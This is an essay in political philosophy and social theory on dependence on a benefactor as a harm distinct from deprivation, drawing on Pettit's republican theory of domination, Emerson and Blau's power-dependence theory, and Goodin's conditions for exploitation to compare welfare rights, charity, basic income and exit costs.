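# Dependence on a Benefactor as a Harm Distinct from Deprivation

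## What it means to be harmed by support that continues

Dependence on a benefactor means living wholly or largely on support that someone else controls. The benefactor may be a relative, an employer, a charity, a company or a state, and may have good or bad motives. Most research on poverty measures what people lack. According to a much older line of thought, people can lack nothing and still be badly off, because another party decides whether their support continues. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces this idea to the Romans, who used the word *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on a master's will, however much latitude the master allowed. Political philosophers who call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, now apply the idea to spouses, employees and people who live on charity or welfare.

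Two imaginary towns help isolate the claim. Every household in Lawton and Grantley receives the same income, standard of housing and medical care, and nobody in either town works for a living. Lawton's residents are entitled to all this by statute, and if a payment fails to arrive, they can ask a court to order the provider to pay. In Grantley, a foundation provides everything without any legal obligation to do so. Its trustees can cut the income, add a condition or stop altogether, and no court would hear a complaint, but in thirty years they have never reduced anything. Incomes, health and housing are the same in both towns. What, if anything, is worse in Grantley?

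People who lived entirely on the output of AI systems owned by others would face the same question. They might be very comfortable but have no wage to fall back on and no say in whether the comfort lasted.

*Deprivation* is lacking the goods needed for a decent life, and neither town is deprived. *Dependence* is needing something from a particular source and having few or difficult ways to get it elsewhere. Both towns are dependent, so dependence alone cannot explain the difference between them. An *exit option* is an alternative source of support that a person could turn to without undue hardship. A Grantley resident whose brother would house her in another city has one, so she depends less on the foundation.

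*Discretion* is the benefactor's freedom to give, reduce, attach conditions to or stop support as it chooses. Grantley's trustees have it. Lawton's residents instead have an *entitlement*, which is support that the provider owes them under rules they can enforce. *Conditionality* means making support depend on what the recipient does, says or is. It can exist without discretion, since Lawton's statute might require everyone to have a yearly medical check. Discretion can also exist without conditionality, as it does for Grantley's trustees, who could set any condition but currently set none.

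### Power that a benefactor never uses

The best-known account of what is wrong in Grantley is Pettit's theory of domination. Pettit (2010), in *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese version of an essay from 1996, sets out three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other,
2. it can use that capacity at will and with impunity,
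3. the interference would affect certain choices open to the other.

Interference here is a more or less deliberate attempt to worsen someone's choices by force, threat or manipulation. Accidents, bribes and rewards do not count. The capacity to interfere must be ready for use, so a crowd that would first have to organise itself to overpower someone does not yet have it. "With impunity" means that the interfering party faces no penalty and owes nobody a justification, and "at will" means that it can begin when it likes, without waiting for an event that would license it. The words "certain choices" are included because power often has a limited range. A husband may dominate his wife only at home, and an employer may dominate a worker only on the job.

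None of the conditions requires actual interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of a well-meaning master who has the legal right to whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, gives a milder example. A person can walk through any of a row of open doors, but only because a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at his own discretion lets her.

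A natural objection is that this is only a worry about risk, since a drought or a financial crash might also end Grantley's support, and neither is a master. Pettit's 2026 paper separates two situations that the objection treats as one. In the first, some agent may one day gain power over a person. In the second, an existing agent can already act against her. Both give her reason to worry in proportion to how likely the harm is, but Pettit argues that an existing power gives her a further complaint, which remains however unlikely its use. Someone who rejects this because they think only probabilities matter should conclude that Grantley is no worse than Lawton, provided that its trustees are reliable enough.

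A second difficulty, specific to benefactors, is that declining to make a gift ordinarily leaves the other person where she was, so it does not look like interference. Pettit answers that the baseline for judging interference depends on context. A pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the patient, and so does one who agrees to sell only on extortionate terms. On this view, being the only doctor or police officer in the district, whose help others may need in an emergency, is a source of power, like wealth or physical strength.

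Robert Taylor's *Donation without Domination* quotes a passage in which Pettit applies this to charity. A person who desperately needs a rich benefactor's help will put up with petty interference and be "disposed to placate them at any cost". Taylor also quotes the political theorist Frank Lovett, for whom depending on anyone who can arbitrarily withhold what a person needs to meet basic needs is already domination. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett makes dependence part of the definition of domination, which people suffer to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Pettit's three conditions do not mention dependence, which he treats only as one way that someone can acquire the power. The two definitions give the same result for Grantley, where most residents have nowhere else to go.

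Pettit conceded in 2012 that charity might not dominate the needy if they had so many benefactors that they relied on the goodwill of none in particular. Taylor bases a policy on that concession, arguing that no donor can dictate terms where many compete and recipients can move freely between them. Taylor grants that unregulated charity is unlikely to work like this, and would have the state subsidise charities, stop them from colluding and tell recipients what is on offer. If this is right, the problem in Grantley comes from having only one foundation rather than from private giving as such.

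The exclusion of rewards also needs qualifying. Pettit holds that an offer merely adds an option if a person can refuse it, but reduces her freedom as a penalty would if she cannot. Suppose Grantley's trustees offered a bonus to residents who joined the town choir. Anyone could decline and keep the ordinary income. If the trustees instead offered next year's income on the same terms, the offer would still be worded as a reward, but a resident with no exit option would have to join.

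Critics object that the theory condemns too much. Marilyn Friedman, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* entry, points out that any carer could throw a frail patient down the stairs, so the theory makes ordinary care suspect. Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. M. Victoria Costa objects that women who escape interference by ingratiating themselves with a powerful man would then no longer count as dominated. A narrower change is to judge people's dominating power by what they can do without risking a sanction. A nurse who would face prosecution for harming a patient then has much less dominating power than a nurse who would not. This test fits the words "with impunity", and Grantley's trustees still count as dominating under it.

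Under the theory, someone must also hold the power. The same entry describes a thought experiment by Gwilym David Blunt, in which a legislator sets up an oppressive regime, leaves it to automatons that nobody can reprogram, and dies. The automatons are too simple to count as agents, so any domination must come from the system itself. Blunt thinks the case is conceivable but impracticable for now. Republicans usually hold that laws and systems give agents power, and "benefactor" here always means an agent.

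### Four separate claims

People who object to Grantley may be making any of four claims, and each can be true when the others are false.

Exposure to withdrawal means that the trustees can stop the support when they like. Someone could establish this by reading the foundation's deed and the local law, and it can be true without the residents knowing it. Pettit notes that a person may learn only afterwards that someone had this kind of power over her, and that she was therefore less free than she had thought.

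The claim about pressure to comply concerns conduct. Residents may avoid criticising the trustees, or vote as the trustees would wish. Exposure makes this more likely but does not guarantee it, since some people are defiant and others are unaware of the danger. People in Lawton may also face pressure if the statute ties income to behaviour. Pettit observes that a person may defer to someone in the hope of winning patronage, and does not count this as a sign of domination. A resident who flatters a trustee to get a larger house is in a different position from a neighbour who keeps quiet to avoid losing her house, although the two may behave in much the same way.

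The unpayable debt claim is that people who receive support year after year, and can return nothing of comparable worth, come to owe their benefactor a debt they cannot repay. A court would not necessarily be able to remove that debt. If the foundation irrevocably signed its whole endowment over to the residents, their exposure would end that day, but their sense of owing might well grow. People who believe that a benefactor is only giving them what was already theirs may feel no debt, even while they remain fully exposed.

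The claim about lowered status is that recipients come to rank below other people. Pettit's 2026 paper is largely a reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who calls this kind of inferiority subordination and regards it as a more basic complaint than domination. In Pettit's summary, subordination arises only when the people involved register the difference between them, for example when the stronger party welcomes it, or when the weaker party feels afraid or grateful that the stronger has not used their power. It also holds only between individual people, so a Grantley resident could be the inferior of the trustees but not of the foundation.

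Because subordination depends on attitudes, a change of attitude can end it without changing who holds power. Pettit's example is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Torvald's complete goodwill would end Nora's subordination, but on Pettit's view she would still be unfree, because the law would still give him that power.

Status can fall in Lawton as well, because a legal right to a payment does not protect the recipient from contempt. *Varieties of economic dependence* (Cockburn, 2021) collects politicians' statements about people on state benefits. Donald Trump called welfare dependency "morally offensive" in 2011, before becoming president, and David Cameron, as British prime minister, described claimants as trapped in a "fog of dependency".

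All four claims differ from a complaint about poverty. A poor farmer who owns her land and answers to nobody has no benefactor, while a courtier can depend on one and still live comfortably on a generous royal pension. But poverty helps to create a benefactor's power. Pettit warns that people who are homeless, hungry or urgently ill may have to rely on whatever philanthropists or exploiters offer them.

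Dependence is also distinct from inequality. Under Pettit's test, a person is free if she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere with her. He accepts that people who pass this test may differ in wealth, with only some travelling by chauffeur-driven car or private plane.

The loss of meaningful work would affect both towns equally, since nobody works in either. Cockburn reports a related argument by Alex Gourevitch that a basic income might free people from having to take a job, but they would still depend on employers for whatever is valuable in work itself.

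### Who provides the support, and how

Lawton and Grantley both live on resources that come from elsewhere, so choosing between them means choosing between forms of dependence. Cockburn classifies these forms by who provides the support and how it reaches the recipient. Personal dependence is reliance on particular known individuals, such as a spouse, while impersonal dependence is reliance on anonymous others, such as the taxpayers who fund a benefit. Dependence is practical when somebody must decide whether to grant access, as when a house buyer waits for a lender's decision. It is structural when institutions transfer the resources systematically, without a fresh decision each time, as with a firm welfare right. (Other writers use "structural dependence" differently, to mean workers' reliance on the owners of capital.) Personal and impersonal dependence can each be practical or structural,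 and most of the examples below are Cockburn's.

| | Practical: someone decides | Structural: rules carry the support |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | A parent at home who relies on a partner's wages and has to ask for money | A child whose father pays maintenance under a court order |
| **Impersonal** | A house buyer who needs a bank to approve a mortgage | A claimant with an enforceable welfare right, or a landlord who lives on rents |

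Lawton belongs in the lower right-hand cell. Grantley's dependence is practical, and it becomes more personal the better the residents know the trustees.

The table includes the landlord because Cockburn argues that an income from rents relies on other people's work and on legal enforcement just as a welfare payment does, so it is inconsistent to call only the claimant dependent. For the same reason, Cockburn does not tie dependence to basic needs, whereas Lovett's remark about charity does. Cockburn also counts students whose parents pay their tuition fees and industries that rely on subsidies as dependent. This removes some of the stigma from the word, but it also means that the word alone cannot identify a harm. A landlord with secure title and a parent who has to ask for housekeeping money are both dependent, but only the parent has to worry about the mood of the person who provides the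 money.

Different kinds of benefactors also tend to ask for different things in return. Cockburn links personal dependence to demands for sex, emotional care or housework. Impersonal dependence brings paperwork, appointments and rules about who may live in a house. These may be harsh, but they are at least open to public scrutiny. One kind of dependence can also turn into the other when support passes through another person. Universal Credit, the British benefit that is replacing several older ones, goes to one person in each household, who has a claim against the state under published rules. A partner with no other income has to ask that person for money.

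## How benefits that cannot be repaid become power

A partner who has to ask for money usually cannot repay it. In the early 1960s two American sociologists, Richard Emerson and Peter Blau, tried to explain how one-sided support turns into power, even when the provider never sought any. Emerson wrote the relation as a pair of equations, and Blau asked what a person who needs support could do other than comply.

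### Emerson's equations

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, each of which may be a person or a group. He objected to ranking people by how powerful they are. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so calling her powerful means little unless we say over whom.

Suppose B needs something from A. B's dependence on A rises with B's stake (how much B wants what A controls) and falls with availability (how easily B could get the same thing elsewhere). For example, a child depends more on a playmate the more she enjoys playing with others and the fewer other children she knows.

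Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. This power becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do, but it exists beforehand. The demand may have nothing to do with the benefit, since someone who depends on another person for love and respect might follow that person into crime. Emerson then equated each party's power with the other's dependence:

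- A's power over B = B's dependence on A
- B's power over A = A's dependence on B

A's *power advantage* is A's power over B minus B's power over A. If the two powers are equal, neither has an advantage, but each may still have great power over the other. Emerson's example is Leopold and Loeb, two Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924. They depended on each other far more than casual friends do, so each could have strong control over the other.

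Emerson gave no formula for combining stake and availability, which he considered a matter for experiment, so the formula and numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose dependence is stake divided by availability, where an availability of 1 means there is no other source. A resident of Grantley, the imaginary town that lives on a foundation's discretionary support, has a stake of 8 in her income and nowhere else to get it, so her dependence is 8. The foundation has a stake of 2 in having her appear in its annual report, but other residents would do almost as well, so availability is also 2 and its dependence on her is 1. The foundation's power advantage is the difference, 7.

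Emerson identified four "balancing operations" that reduce a power advantage. Each row below the first halves or doubles one of the original numbers.

| What changes | Resident's dependence | Foundation's dependence | Foundation's power advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 7 |
| She wants the income less | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 3 |
| She finds another source | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 3 |
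| Residents give the trustees status | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 6 |
| Residents form a coalition | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 6 |

A person who wants less withdraws from the relation, as a child might lose interest in games that another child always directs. Finding other sources makes the person less dependent on any one of them. Emerson cites an account of Hopi families in which children relied on many "mothers", so no one woman had as much power over a child as a sole mother would.

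When the weaker party gives the stronger party status, the stronger party comes to want more from the weaker one. Prestige is easy to give and many people value it highly, so residents who name a park after the trustees may gain some influence over them, though an outsider could easily mistake the gesture for servility.

A coalition takes away the stronger party's alternatives. If all the residents refuse to appear in the annual report until the trustees have met every one of them, the foundation can no longer replace one resident with another. Emerson's historical example is the organisation of workers. He distinguished forming a coalition from gaining more friends. If two children who both play with a third become friends, each gains another playmate, but they form a coalition only when they deal with the third child as a unit.

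In the table, status and coalition achieve much less than the other two operations because the foundation wants little from the residents. The size of the gap depends on the invented numbers, but whatever the numbers, a foundation that wanted nothing from the residents would lose nothing if they boycotted it.

### Getting used to it

People can also adapt to a demand without reducing the other person's power to make it. Emerson called this *cost reduction* and gave an old-fashioned example. A young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to go on dates, and the man who occasionally takes her out, while also seeing other women, makes sexual advances. If she gives up on dating and turns to a career, his power over her falls. If she revises her moral views so that the advances no longer trouble her, she avoids one painful conflict. But he can still make new demands, because she wants to date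 as much as before and has no more people to date than before.

The Grantley resident might similarly hate having her photograph taken at first, then come to think of it as an honour after a few years of annual reports. She would be happier, but no number in the top row of the table would change. Emerson suspected that cost reduction also helps to explain why people in low castes are submissive and why some victims come to identify with an aggressor. He thought cost reduction tended to deepen and stabilise relationships.

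A recipient's contentment is hard to interpret. She may have no complaint because her benefactor has little power over her, or because her values have changed and she no longer minds what her benefactor requires. Measuring power by counting quarrels would miss the second case, since she no longer resists.

### Compliance as the remaining payment

Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, complained that Emerson's interest in how power imbalances correct themselves drew attention away from how they arise. Blau traced them to ordinary giving. Someone who gives a valuable present implicitly claims higher status, and the recipient confirms that claim unless she returns something of equal worth. A poor person cannot avoid this by declining the present, because everyone will assume she could not have repaid it. If she accepts it and cannot repay it, she owes the giver something, apart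 from any shame involved.

The debt becomes power when the need recurs. According to Blau, someone who regularly needs a service from another person has four ways to avoid submitting to him:

1. give him something he wants enough to provide the service in return,
2. get the service from somebody else,
3. force him to provide it,
4. learn to do without it.

If she can do none of these, she has to comply with his wishes, because he can make further help depend on her compliance. Blau observed the same process in work groups. Colleagues who repeatedly need an expert's advice soon find that their respect is not enough to repay it, and deference to the expert's wishes is usually all they have left to offer.

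Blau's list resembles Emerson's, but it includes force, which people may be able to use together even if none of them could alone. Blau also described how a provider can block each way out. The provider can avoid needing anything from recipients, as a gang leader does by not borrowing from his richer followers. He can monopolise the supply, support law and order so that nobody takes it by force, and encourage people to value what he offers. Religious and political movements may free their members from material wants, though Blau adds that the members then depend on the movement.

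A provider who only hands out benefits can have this kind of power if people receive the benefits regularly. Blau distinguished getting someone to do a job by threatening to take $100 from her, which is an exercise of power, from offering her $100 to do it, which is an ordinary exchange. But regular payment blurs the difference. Employees come to count on their wages, so dismissal feels like a punishment and the threat of it works as one. Even a Christmas bonus can become part of what employees expect, while the employer still thinks of it as a present. This is a psychological counterpart to Pettit's view that the baseline for interference depends on context. After thirty years of uninterrupted support, Grantley's residents would experience a cut as a loss, whatever the foundation's deed called it.

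Blau measured a person's dependence by the gap between what she gets from a provider and the best she could get elsewhere. Generosity can therefore increase dependence. An employee whose salary is well above the market rate has more to lose than one whose pay any local firm would match, and the employer can ask more of her. If Grantley's foundation raised everyone's income by half, the residents would be further from deprivation but more dependent. Blau pointed out that people can regain their independence by accepting no more than they could get elsewhere, although this is often difficult; a Grantley resident with no exit option would have to accept nothing.

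By the same measure, a provider loses power by using it. An employer who cuts pay or assigns unpleasant work makes other jobs more attractive, which reduces the employees' dependence. This limit protects employees only if they can get another job. If the alternative is destitution, an employer can make the terms much worse before anyone prefers to leave.

Giving does not always bring power over the receiver. In the ceremonial exchanges of the Trobriand Islands, commoners gave to their chief without gaining any authority over him. Blau attributes this to the islanders regarding the gifts as repayment for the chief's leadership.

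### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Emerson and the sociologist Karen Cook later tested the link between position and power. In their experiments (Cook and Emerson, 1978), participants traded in small networks, and the researchers varied how much each trade was worth. *Social Exchange Networks*, a review by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), describes the two main conditions. Everyone had the same number of possible partners in both, but trades were equally valuable in the balanced networks, while trades with the person at the centre were worth more in the unbalanced ones.

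The difference between what the central person and the others earned shrank to almost nothing in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones. The participants did not know what position they held or how much power it gave them, but the advantage still appeared in their behaviour. Emerson had similarly predicted that if a newcomer befriends only one of two children who have always played together, the befriended child should gradually come to dominate the other, even if neither understands why.

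A powerful position made an unequal outcome more likely but not inevitable. Cook and Emerson also found that participants used their advantage less if they cared about fairness or had formed a commitment to a particular partner. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men did.

Neuhofer and colleagues report that Cook and Gillmore (1984) later tested Emerson's claim about coalitions in an experiment with networks of three people, in which the two weaker ones could combine against the stronger. They often did, and were more likely to when the imbalance was greater. The strong participant and the coalition then divided the profits almost equally. But the setting favoured coalitions, because only two people had to agree and the stronger participant needed to trade with them to earn anything worthwhile. Thousands of recipients would find it harder to organise, and their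 benefactor might not need them.

Emerson's followers did less well when they tried to supply the exact function he had left open. Cook and Yamagishi proposed that two parties settle on the division at which each depends equally on the other, given the best deal each could get elsewhere. When Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories of exchange in 2008, this one ranked ninth. A model that Willer had helped develop ranked first. It combined people's positions in the network with how strongly they would resist a poor deal. The result counts against Cook and Yamagishi's formula more than against Emerson's general claim that better alternatives bring more power.

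Willer's school put more weight on the risk of being left without a trade. *Actors' Responses to Outcomes in Exchange Networks* tested how this risk might affect people's behaviour in five networks. Participants who regularly secured a trade generally raised their demands, while those who regularly missed out lowered theirs, though the two responses were not equally strong. This could explain how an advantage emerges without anyone knowing about it, since people need only notice whether their last offer succeeded.

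However, most of these experiments involved bargaining, and a benefactor may never bargain. The sociologist Linda Molm compared negotiated deals with exchanges in which each person does the other a favour without knowing whether it will be returned. Her *Power, Trust, and Fairness* (2003) reports that favours led to weaker use of power and more trust than equivalent negotiated deals. An earlier laboratory experiment by Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, only partly supported their specific predictions. Even so, we can't assume that someone who gives freely will press an advantage as hard as someone who negotiates. But the recipients in Molm's experiments could return favours, and people who live wholly on support may be unable to.

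### When law, love or habit restrains the benefactor

Equating one party's power with the other's dependence seems to leave out the personal ties and legal duties that stop people from using others' needs against them. It implies that a mother has enormous power over her baby, and that an official who pays a pension has enormous power over the pensioner. That sounds wrong if the mother would never abandon the baby and the law would not let the official stop the pension.

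Emerson used the idea of a coalition to explain legal and institutional limits on power. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty support the demand. If the dean punished the lecturer for refusing to polish the dean's car, the same colleagues would take the lecturer's side. A legal right can work the same way. In Lawton, where residents have a statutory claim to their income, an official who withheld a payment would face a court and everyone who enforces its orders. A resident there needs the money as much as anyone in Grantley does, but she has another way to get it if the official refuses. She is protected only as long as other people are willing to enforce her claim.

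Love can reduce the stronger party's power by giving them something to lose. A mother who would be miserable if her grown-up son stopped speaking to her depends on him, even if he lives entirely on her money, so she has less power over him than she would if only money mattered. But affection may be least common where a recipient most needs its protection. Lawler and Yoon, in *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations*, found that repeated exchange produced cohesion between partners of equal power but not between unequal ones, although a shared group identity did reduce exploitation by people in central positions. A benefactor can also want what is good for someone without needing her. A devoted father might stop his daughter's allowance because he thinks she is about to marry the wrong man.

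A benefactor's habit of never withdrawing a benefit changes neither the recipient's stake nor her alternatives, so it does not reduce the benefactor's power. According to an argument in the encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power*, people may comply without waiting for a demand because they know what a powerful person could do. A 1994 experiment by Zelditch and Ford supported this argument, which the entry contrasts with the political scientist Robert Dahl's view that power has an effect only when someone uses it. Residents could therefore have kept their criticisms to themselves even if Grantley's trustees never cut the income.

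The objection exposes a gap in the equations, because dependence gives a provider power only if the provider can withhold the benefit. Everyone depends on sunlight, but this gives nobody power because nobody can withhold it. Blau came close to this point when he noted that only a person's current employer can take away the wages she is used to, while other employers can only offer her better ones. A benefactor's power therefore depends on discretion over the benefit as well as on the recipient's need. A woman may have no income except an annuity from an irrevocable trust, but the bank that must pay her every month cannot use the payments to control how she votes.

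## When dependence can be exploited

In the 1980s the political philosopher Robert Goodin listed need and discretion among the conditions for exploiting a dependent person. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argued that people have duties to anyone who is vulnerable to their choices, even if they have promised that person nothing. In *Reasons for Welfare* (1988), he answered the complaint that welfare states make people dependent. Cockburn quotes his view that "the problem of dependency is the problem of exploitation".

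### Goodin's four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* entry quotes Goodin's conditions from a chapter he published in 1988. A dependence is exploitable only if all four hold:

1. the relationship is unequal,
2. the weaker party needs what the stronger party supplies,
3. the weaker party relies on a particular supplier for it,
4. that supplier has discretion over it.

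The first three conditions resemble Emerson's power advantage, stake and availability, and the fourth supplies what his equations left out.

Suppose Marta has diabetes and lives on a small island. The only boatman brings her insulin from the mainland as a favour, and she has nothing he particularly wants. He could ask for almost anything in return, such as her vote on the island council.

The relationship would be more equal if Marta owned the island's only cold store and the boatman's catch would rot without it. He could still withhold her insulin, but she could let his catch spoil. If he brought her wine instead of insulin, she might tolerate some rudeness to keep getting it, but she could do without it if he went too far. If the island had three boats, she could order from someone else. Or the health service might hire the boatman under a contract with a heavy fine for every missed delivery.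 Marta would need the insulin as much as before, and he would still bring it, but he could no longer demand her vote in return.

Even when all four conditions hold, the boatman might not be exploiting Marta. The encyclopedia entry defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, so a surgeon who charges a desperate patient a reasonable fee does not exploit the patient, and neither does a boatman who charges the usual freight. If he stopped his trips out of spite, he would wrong Marta without exploiting her, because an exploiter has to gain something. People can exploit someone who does not depend on them, for example by selling photographs of that person without their knowledge. According to *General Exploitation Theory*, dependency is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation, but it can make resisting or leaving harder.

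Benefactors can defend themselves with what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, which holds that if someone has the right to refuse a deal, making it cannot be worse than refusing it, as long as both sides agree and benefit and the deal harms no outsider. The trustees of Grantley's foundation, who owe the residents nothing by law, could say that an income with conditions is better than no income. One reply is that refusing to help may be worse than we thought. Another is that the trustees could also pay the income without conditions. Similarly, a shopkeeper who doubles the price of a snow shovel to $30 in a blizzard leaves the buyer better off than she would be without a shovel, but worse off than at the usual $15.

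*Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) objects to another part of Goodin's theory, the stronger party's duty to hold back no matter what caused the weaker party's trouble. Such a duty creates a moral hazard, since Marta might stop keeping spare insulin if she knew that the boatman had to deliver it cheaply. Goodin had already considered such incentives in *Against Personal Responsibility for Welfare* (2009), arguing that no one should try letting people suffer without strong evidence that it would change their behaviour. In any case, the objection concerns what the boatman owes Marta, but he can exploit her whether she has been careless or unlucky.

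### Relatives and officials

In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, Goodin (1985) criticized politicians who wanted people to rely less on the state. He argued that "self-reliance" in practice meant relying on families. Relatives necessarily have discretion over what they give, but officials who administer welfare rights need not, so he found heavy reliance on relatives more objectionable than equally heavy reliance on the state.

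Suppose an old man lives with his daughter, and she decides how warm to keep the house, whether he can have a taxi to see his friends, and how long he can stay. If a court ordered her to pay him a fixed sum, he would be entitled to that part of his support, but she would still decide the rest. A pensions clerk who works from a table of ages and rates has much less to decide.

Goodin wrote in 2009 that depending on one's family can be good when the family is loving. He objected to campaigns against dependency because they ignored some kinds of dependence and required others. In 1996, shortly before Congress passed a welfare reform with "personal responsibility" in its title, President Clinton ordered teenage mothers on welfare to live with their parents. A seventeen-year-old mother who got on badly with her parents then needed their goodwill as well as the welfare office's money.

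The claim about officials is only that rules *can* bind them, and Goodin's later evidence shows how insecure claimants may still be. Welfare reforms across the richer countries required claimants to sign agreements to look for work or do similar things, and in the United States and Australia officials removed a quarter or more of recipients for breaking these agreements. Even when claimants only had to attend an interview, 5 to 10 per cent missed it. Goodin points out that many of them never got the message, had a sick child, or waited for a bus that didn't come. Appeals overturned a third of the Australian sanctions. The right to appeal is an advantage over family support, since the old man has nobody to appeal to if his daughter turns the heating down, but a claimant still needs something to live on until her appeal succeeds.

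Taylor thinks officials will always have some discretion if support has conditions, because they must judge whether a claimant has looked hard enough for work and decide whether to stop the money. They may use those powers to take bribes, protect their own jobs or punish people they disapprove of. Lovett believes even a means test leaves officials too much discretion.

State support can also make recipients more reliant on one provider. Taylor cites estimates that private giving falls by 50 to 73 cents for every extra dollar of public spending. Recipients then receive more in total, but a larger share of it comes from the state.

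### Removing discretion with a basic income

Pettit and Lovett therefore favour an unconditional basic income, a regular cash payment to each person regardless of income, work or behaviour. A caseworker has nothing to judge. Because the money goes to individuals, people do not have to ask the head of the household for it. If the payment is large enough, they can also refuse a bad job.

But legislators would still have discretion over a basic income. Taylor suggests that voters who saw people surfing all day at public expense might bring back conditions on it. Some republicans would protect the payment in the constitution, which would make it harder to abolish but also harder to introduce. Swiss voters rejected a generous basic income in 2016, with 77 per cent against.

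Cost is another obstacle. Taylor calculates that if the United States had divided all its public social spending except health care equally, each person would have received about $5,600 in 2013, when the poverty line for a single adult was about $12,000. The same division would have given each person about $9,000 to $11,000 in Denmark, Finland, France, Norway and Sweden. People who cannot live on the payment still depend on an employer, a relative or whoever controls a conditional benefit.

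Vrousalis (2013) argues in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* that exploitation is a matter of power and vulnerability rather than unfair shares, and that a basic income will not normally be enough to end it. For example, Marta could have a comfortable income and still depend on the only boatman available to her.

### Removing reliance on a single giver

Taylor's competing charities would keep much of their discretion but have no monopoly. In a perfectly competitive labour market, an employer who underpays loses workers to rivals. Taylor regards a donation as a price, like a wage, which benefactors pay for gratitude, status, the satisfaction of helping or, in some cases, the pleasure of controlling people. By the same logic, a charity that requires churchgoing should lose recipients to one that does not.

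Giving recipients a choice of charities takes a good deal of public organisation. Recipients must be free to move, a right that England's Poor Laws and China's residence permits have both restricted. They also need to compare what different charities offer, and the state would have to publish the comparison because charities have little reason to advertise their rivals. Where there are too few charities, the state would either pay for people to move or open its own service, which must remain one provider among many.

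People who care about the poor may leave the giving to others, so Taylor would add generous public subsidies. The state could pay charities directly, offer donors tax breaks, or give people vouchers to donate to the charities they prefer. Larger vouchers for poorer donors would limit the influence of the rich.

Collusion would defeat the scheme. If twenty charities all refuse to help anyone who drinks, a drinker has no more choice than if there were only one. Taylor would extend antitrust law to charities, even well-meaning ones, partly to prevent anything like the company town of Pullman, whose founder kept rival charities out. In the 1920s Herbert Hoover, the future American president, wanted experts to coordinate private charities and reduce duplication, and Taylor sees this as Pullman's system on a national scale. If a group of soup kitchens merged to save money, they might feed more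 people but also gain power over all of them, and Taylor could only speculate about how a court would rule.

Charities might also adopt the same rules without any agreement, in which case an antitrust authority would have no conspiracy to break up. Under one of Taylor's options, officials would award grants according to results, such as how many clients escape poverty. Every charity would then have a reason to choose people who were likely to escape it soon and turn away those with the worst problems.

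The comparison with employers is also imperfect, because an employer who loses a worker loses what she produces, while a charity with a long waiting list may lose nothing when a recipient leaves. The charity has to compete for recipients only if they bring money or something else it wants. Taylor's vouchers belong to donors, so they would make charities compete for recipients only indirectly, although larger vouchers for the poor would give some recipients a say in which charities survive.

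Some people may find that no charity wants to help them. Taylor's example is a systematic refusal to help sex offenders. He expects few groups to be refused by every provider when there are so many, but concedes that aid would not systematically follow need. He would respond with rules against discrimination and more public services. A former prisoner whom every charity in his county has refused might now have a bed in a state hostel. He needs the bed, has nowhere else to go and has nothing that the manager wants. Unless he can enforce a right to stay, all four of Goodin's conditions hold for him, however many charities compete to help his neighbours. An enforceable right would protect him, but it would mean returning to rules that bind officials.

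Taylor prefers both competing charities and a basic income to a conditional welfare state. He does not claim that charities would work better than a basic income, but he thinks they are the more realistic choice in countries where voters dislike taxes. His case is most convincing for recipients whom many charities would want to help.

### What it costs to leave

Both proposals are meant to let people leave someone who mistreats them, but a legal right to leave, even with somewhere to go, may not be enough. Drugge (2025) argues in *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* that we should consider exit costs from the perspective of the person who might leave. People are loss averse, meaning a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. They compare a lower income with what they have now, and they may have a mortgage based on their current income, so they care about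 more than staying above the poverty line.

Drugge applies this to unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a lost wage. In 2022 Danish insurance replaced 78 per cent of take-home pay for a single, childless worker who had earned two-thirds of the average wage. Suppose such a worker takes home €2,000 a month, and that a basic income of €1,000 would be enough to live on. Losing her job would cost her €440 a month with the insurance, but €1,000 if the basic income had replaced the insurance. Neither loss would leave her destitute, but under the basic income her employer could demand more before she would consider resigning.

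That comparison assumes she would get the insurance. Goodin notes that people who simply quit have never been entitled to unemployment benefits, so she might have to persuade an official that she had no choice. If the official refused, she would lose the whole €2,000. If she thought the chance of refusal was above about 36 per cent, she would expect to lose more with the insurance than with the basic income, even before counting her dislike of uncertainty. Because people can count on a basic income, it may do more for their independence than its size suggests.

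Drugge concludes that replacing insurance with a basic income would make well-insured workers more vulnerable to their employers but would help part-time or gig workers who might not qualify for insurance. A basic income would also let people give up work altogether, whereas insurance eventually runs out. The better choice depends on whether a country's officials are fair and whether its workers have many employers to choose from.

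Simon Birnbaum and Jurgen De Wispelaere, whose argument Drugge discusses, point out that people who leave a job may lose health insurance, pension rights and status as well as money, and that leaving can damage their later careers. A government could provide health insurance separately, as Stuart White replies, but status is harder to replace.

Leaving a benefactor can be just as daunting. The Grantley resident whose brother would house her in another city is free to go, but she would have to give up her own house for his spare room, leave her friends and wonder how long his patience would last. So if a trustee asked her to withdraw a critical letter to the newspaper, she might well do it.

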